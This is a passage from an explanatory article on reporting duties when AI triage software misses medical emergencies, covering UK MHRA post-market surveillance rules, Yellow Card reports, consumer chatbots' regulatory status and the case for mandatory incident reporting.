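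*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) took effect on 16 June 2025 (MHRA, *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force*, 2025). They apply in England, Scotland and Wales, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The UK's reporting trigger and deadlines match the EU's. The MHRA's guidance under the same title (2025) lists misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment as examples of indirect harm, so a company can't argue that the infection, and not its software, injured the man. Under the guidance, it must report through the MHRA's online portal even if it is unsure whether the event qualifies.

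The company must report any death within 10 days. It has 15 days to report a deterioration if its existing risk analysis covers the situation that can cause it, for example by listing "fails to escalate sepsis without fever". If the analysis doesn't cover that situation, the MHRA treats the deterioration as unanticipated and the limit is 10 days.

In Britain, the manufacturer has to report a near miss, such as an error that a nurse caught, if the same error could cause death or serious deterioration next time. This rule is much broader than the American one because it doesn't depend on showing that the software malfunctioned.

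A company must also report trends. Its surveillance plan has to state the statistical method it will use to recognise a significant increase in incidents. The MHRA gives the example of a diagnostic test that produces significantly more false negatives than its instructions state. For AI triage, the method could be a CUSUM chart of confirmed emergencies, provided the company also follows up unflagged patients.

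The rules also cover repairs. The MHRA counts a software update as a "field safety corrective action" if it reduces a risk of death or serious harm in devices already in use. The company must normally send the MHRA a report and a draft safety notice before releasing the update, though it can act first in an urgent case. It must also inform the MHRA before any investigation that alters the device in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Overwriting a prompt without saving the old version could be such an alteration.

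Software that a hospital builds for its own use is exempt from these regulations and falls under separate guidance, although missing the man's sepsis would have been just as dangerous if his hospital had written the form.

### Voluntary reports and official investigations

The regulations don't require the man's practice or his family to report the miss. Both can do so voluntarily through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which is open to clinicians and the public. NHS staff can also record it in Learn from Patient Safety Events, the national service for learning from safety incidents. The two have different purposes, and a report to either may not reach the manufacturer.

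When the MHRA notifies a manufacturer of a Yellow Card report from the public, the manufacturer is legally required to investigate within the usual time limits. If the manufacturer decides that the incident isn't reportable, the MHRA can overrule it. A report from the man's daughter could therefore lead to an investigation even if the practice does nothing.

If the man had died, a coroner might have held an inquest. Coroners in England and Wales must write to an organisation that could prevent similar deaths, and it has 56 days to reply. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body examines safety problems across the NHS in England without assigning blame. Both coroners and the Investigations Body can examine how the software, the staff and the family's decisions combined, but neither is designed to count misses.

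NHS England's investigation into the death of William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, shows how much such inquiries can find. He died of sepsis in December 2014, after doctors and the NHS 111 telephone line failed to recognise how ill he was. The investigation's report, published in January 2016, concluded that a doctor taking the 111 call would probably have realised that he needed urgent care. It also criticised the call handlers' software, NHS Pathways, as too crude to pick up the warning signs of sepsis. That version of the software is more than ten years old, so the case is poor evidence about the current one. But the investigation showed that a clinician might have recognised the danger from the child's cries, which a count of calls and dispositions could not have shown.

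### Where consumer chatbots fall

The reporting duty could be different if the man had asked a general chatbot instead of using his practice's form. In all three jurisdictions, whether a product is a medical device depends heavily on the purpose its maker gives it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If that statement is enough to keep it from being a medical device, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the man's sepsis as a device manufacturer, even if the chatbot gave the same advice as the form.

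A disclaimer may not settle the matter, because a tool's functions and marketing can also count. The FDA has not addressed tools for patients, so the status of such chatbots in the United States is unresolved.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses also refers to what a system is *intended* to do, so a general chatbot may fall outside it. If one did count as a triage system, its maker might have to report to a different authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, including supervising systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and receiving incident reports about them. The EU regulation lets the AI Office demand access to such systems, order companies to keep data and impose fines. The power to make companies keep data could matter most for a triage miss, because the conversation may be the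 only record of what the patient was told.

Chatbot makers have said little about how they find misses. In its reply to the Mount Sinai test, OpenAI said that it continuously updates and refines its model, but not how it learns what happened to users. A company could search its conversations for people who return to say that they ended up in hospital. That would find some misses, but the man was too ill to write back, and his family may not have known that he had asked.

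### How many misses reach a regulator

A report about the man reaches the regulator only after four steps. Somebody has to connect the sepsis with the online form, and then tell the company. The employee who receives the message has to recognise it as a possible incident, and the company has to decide that it is reportable. If each step happens half the time, only about 6% of misses reach the regulator, or about six reports from the hypothetical service with 100 missed emergencies. The 50% is invented, but even at 80% per step, more than half of the misses would go unreported.

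The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The FDA's public database of device reports, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), doesn't show how many patients used a device without harm. Ten reports might come from a dangerous product with few users or a good one with millions. Companies that look harder for misses will also have more to report.

An empty search result is just as hard to interpret, because there may have been no misses, or nobody may have traced any to the software. For a chatbot that isn't legally a device, there may be no manufacturer required to file a report.

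Even when a report reaches the regulator, it may be hard to find or use. A company could describe the man's case as a user error, on the grounds that the form included an instruction to call again if he got worse. Someone searching for software faults might then overlook it. The British regulations require the device's identifiers and current location, which makes sense for an infusion pump, but they don't explicitly require the prompt, the rule set or the version of the language model. A company can leave those out and still comply with the list, and the regulator would then have no way to recognise the same fault elsewhere.

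### Should reporting be mandatory?

The European Commission justifies the AI Act's reporting duty as a way to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build trust. In AI triage, early detection is the strongest of these reasons, particularly for rare conditions.

Suppose the same fault causes one known miss at each of 20 services, and a regulator needs two reports to notice the pattern. If each service has a 10% chance of reporting its miss, the regulator has a 61% chance of getting at least two reports. Voluntary reporting might be enough for a common problem. But if the condition is so rare that only three services have seen a miss, the regulator's chance falls to 3%. It would rise to 50% if each service had a 50% chance of reporting. A duty to report makes the most difference for rare conditions, where a single service's own statistics are least useful.

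Reporting could be a considerable burden. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because preparing for them had become more burdensome than expected. In Britain, a missed emergency can be reportable even if the patient wasn't harmed. If all 8.3 million online requests to English general practices in October 2025 had gone through software with the hypothetical service's error rate, it would have missed about 8,300 emergencies. A regulator that received a separate report for each one might not read them carefully, and could overlook a report about a new and dangerous fault.

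The MHRA can already let a company summarise similar incidents in a periodic report once the company knows the cause or has taken corrective action, and the FDA accepts quarterly summaries of malfunctions from some manufacturers. For AI triage, it would make sense for companies to report deaths, serious injuries and new kinds of fault individually, and other misses in a table that also gives the number of confirmed emergencies. That number would let a regulator tell whether a company reports many misses because its system is bad or because it looks hard for errors.

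Fear of blame is harder to deal with, and a legal duty to report can make it worse. A nurse who overlooked the same message as the software may not want anyone to examine the case. Under American rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, but this won't reassure a company whose reports any lawyer can read. The manufacturer depends on its customers to tell it about misses, so punishing practices that come forward would leave the manufacturer with less to report. A practice should at least be able to report a miss without first deciding who was at fault.

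Unclear causation is the weakest of the three objections, because none of the three systems requires proof. Nobody can prove that the man's kidneys would have recovered if he had reached hospital two days earlier, but the FDA requires a report if a device "may have caused or contributed to" the injury, and the British regulations accept a "reasonably possible" causal relationship. Because these thresholds are low, people who read the databases should treat a single report as weak evidence. Waiting for certainty would be worse, because the evidence that the software is at fault often comes from seeing the same error in several patients.

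Responsibility can also be unclear when one company writes the triage rules, another supplies the language model and the practice chooses the threshold. When two manufacturers' devices contribute to an incident, the MHRA expects a report from each. But the supplier of a general-purpose language model may not be a device manufacturer, so if the model caused the miss, the triage company's report may be the only one. Unless the triage company names the model in it, other companies that use the model won't know to check their own systems.
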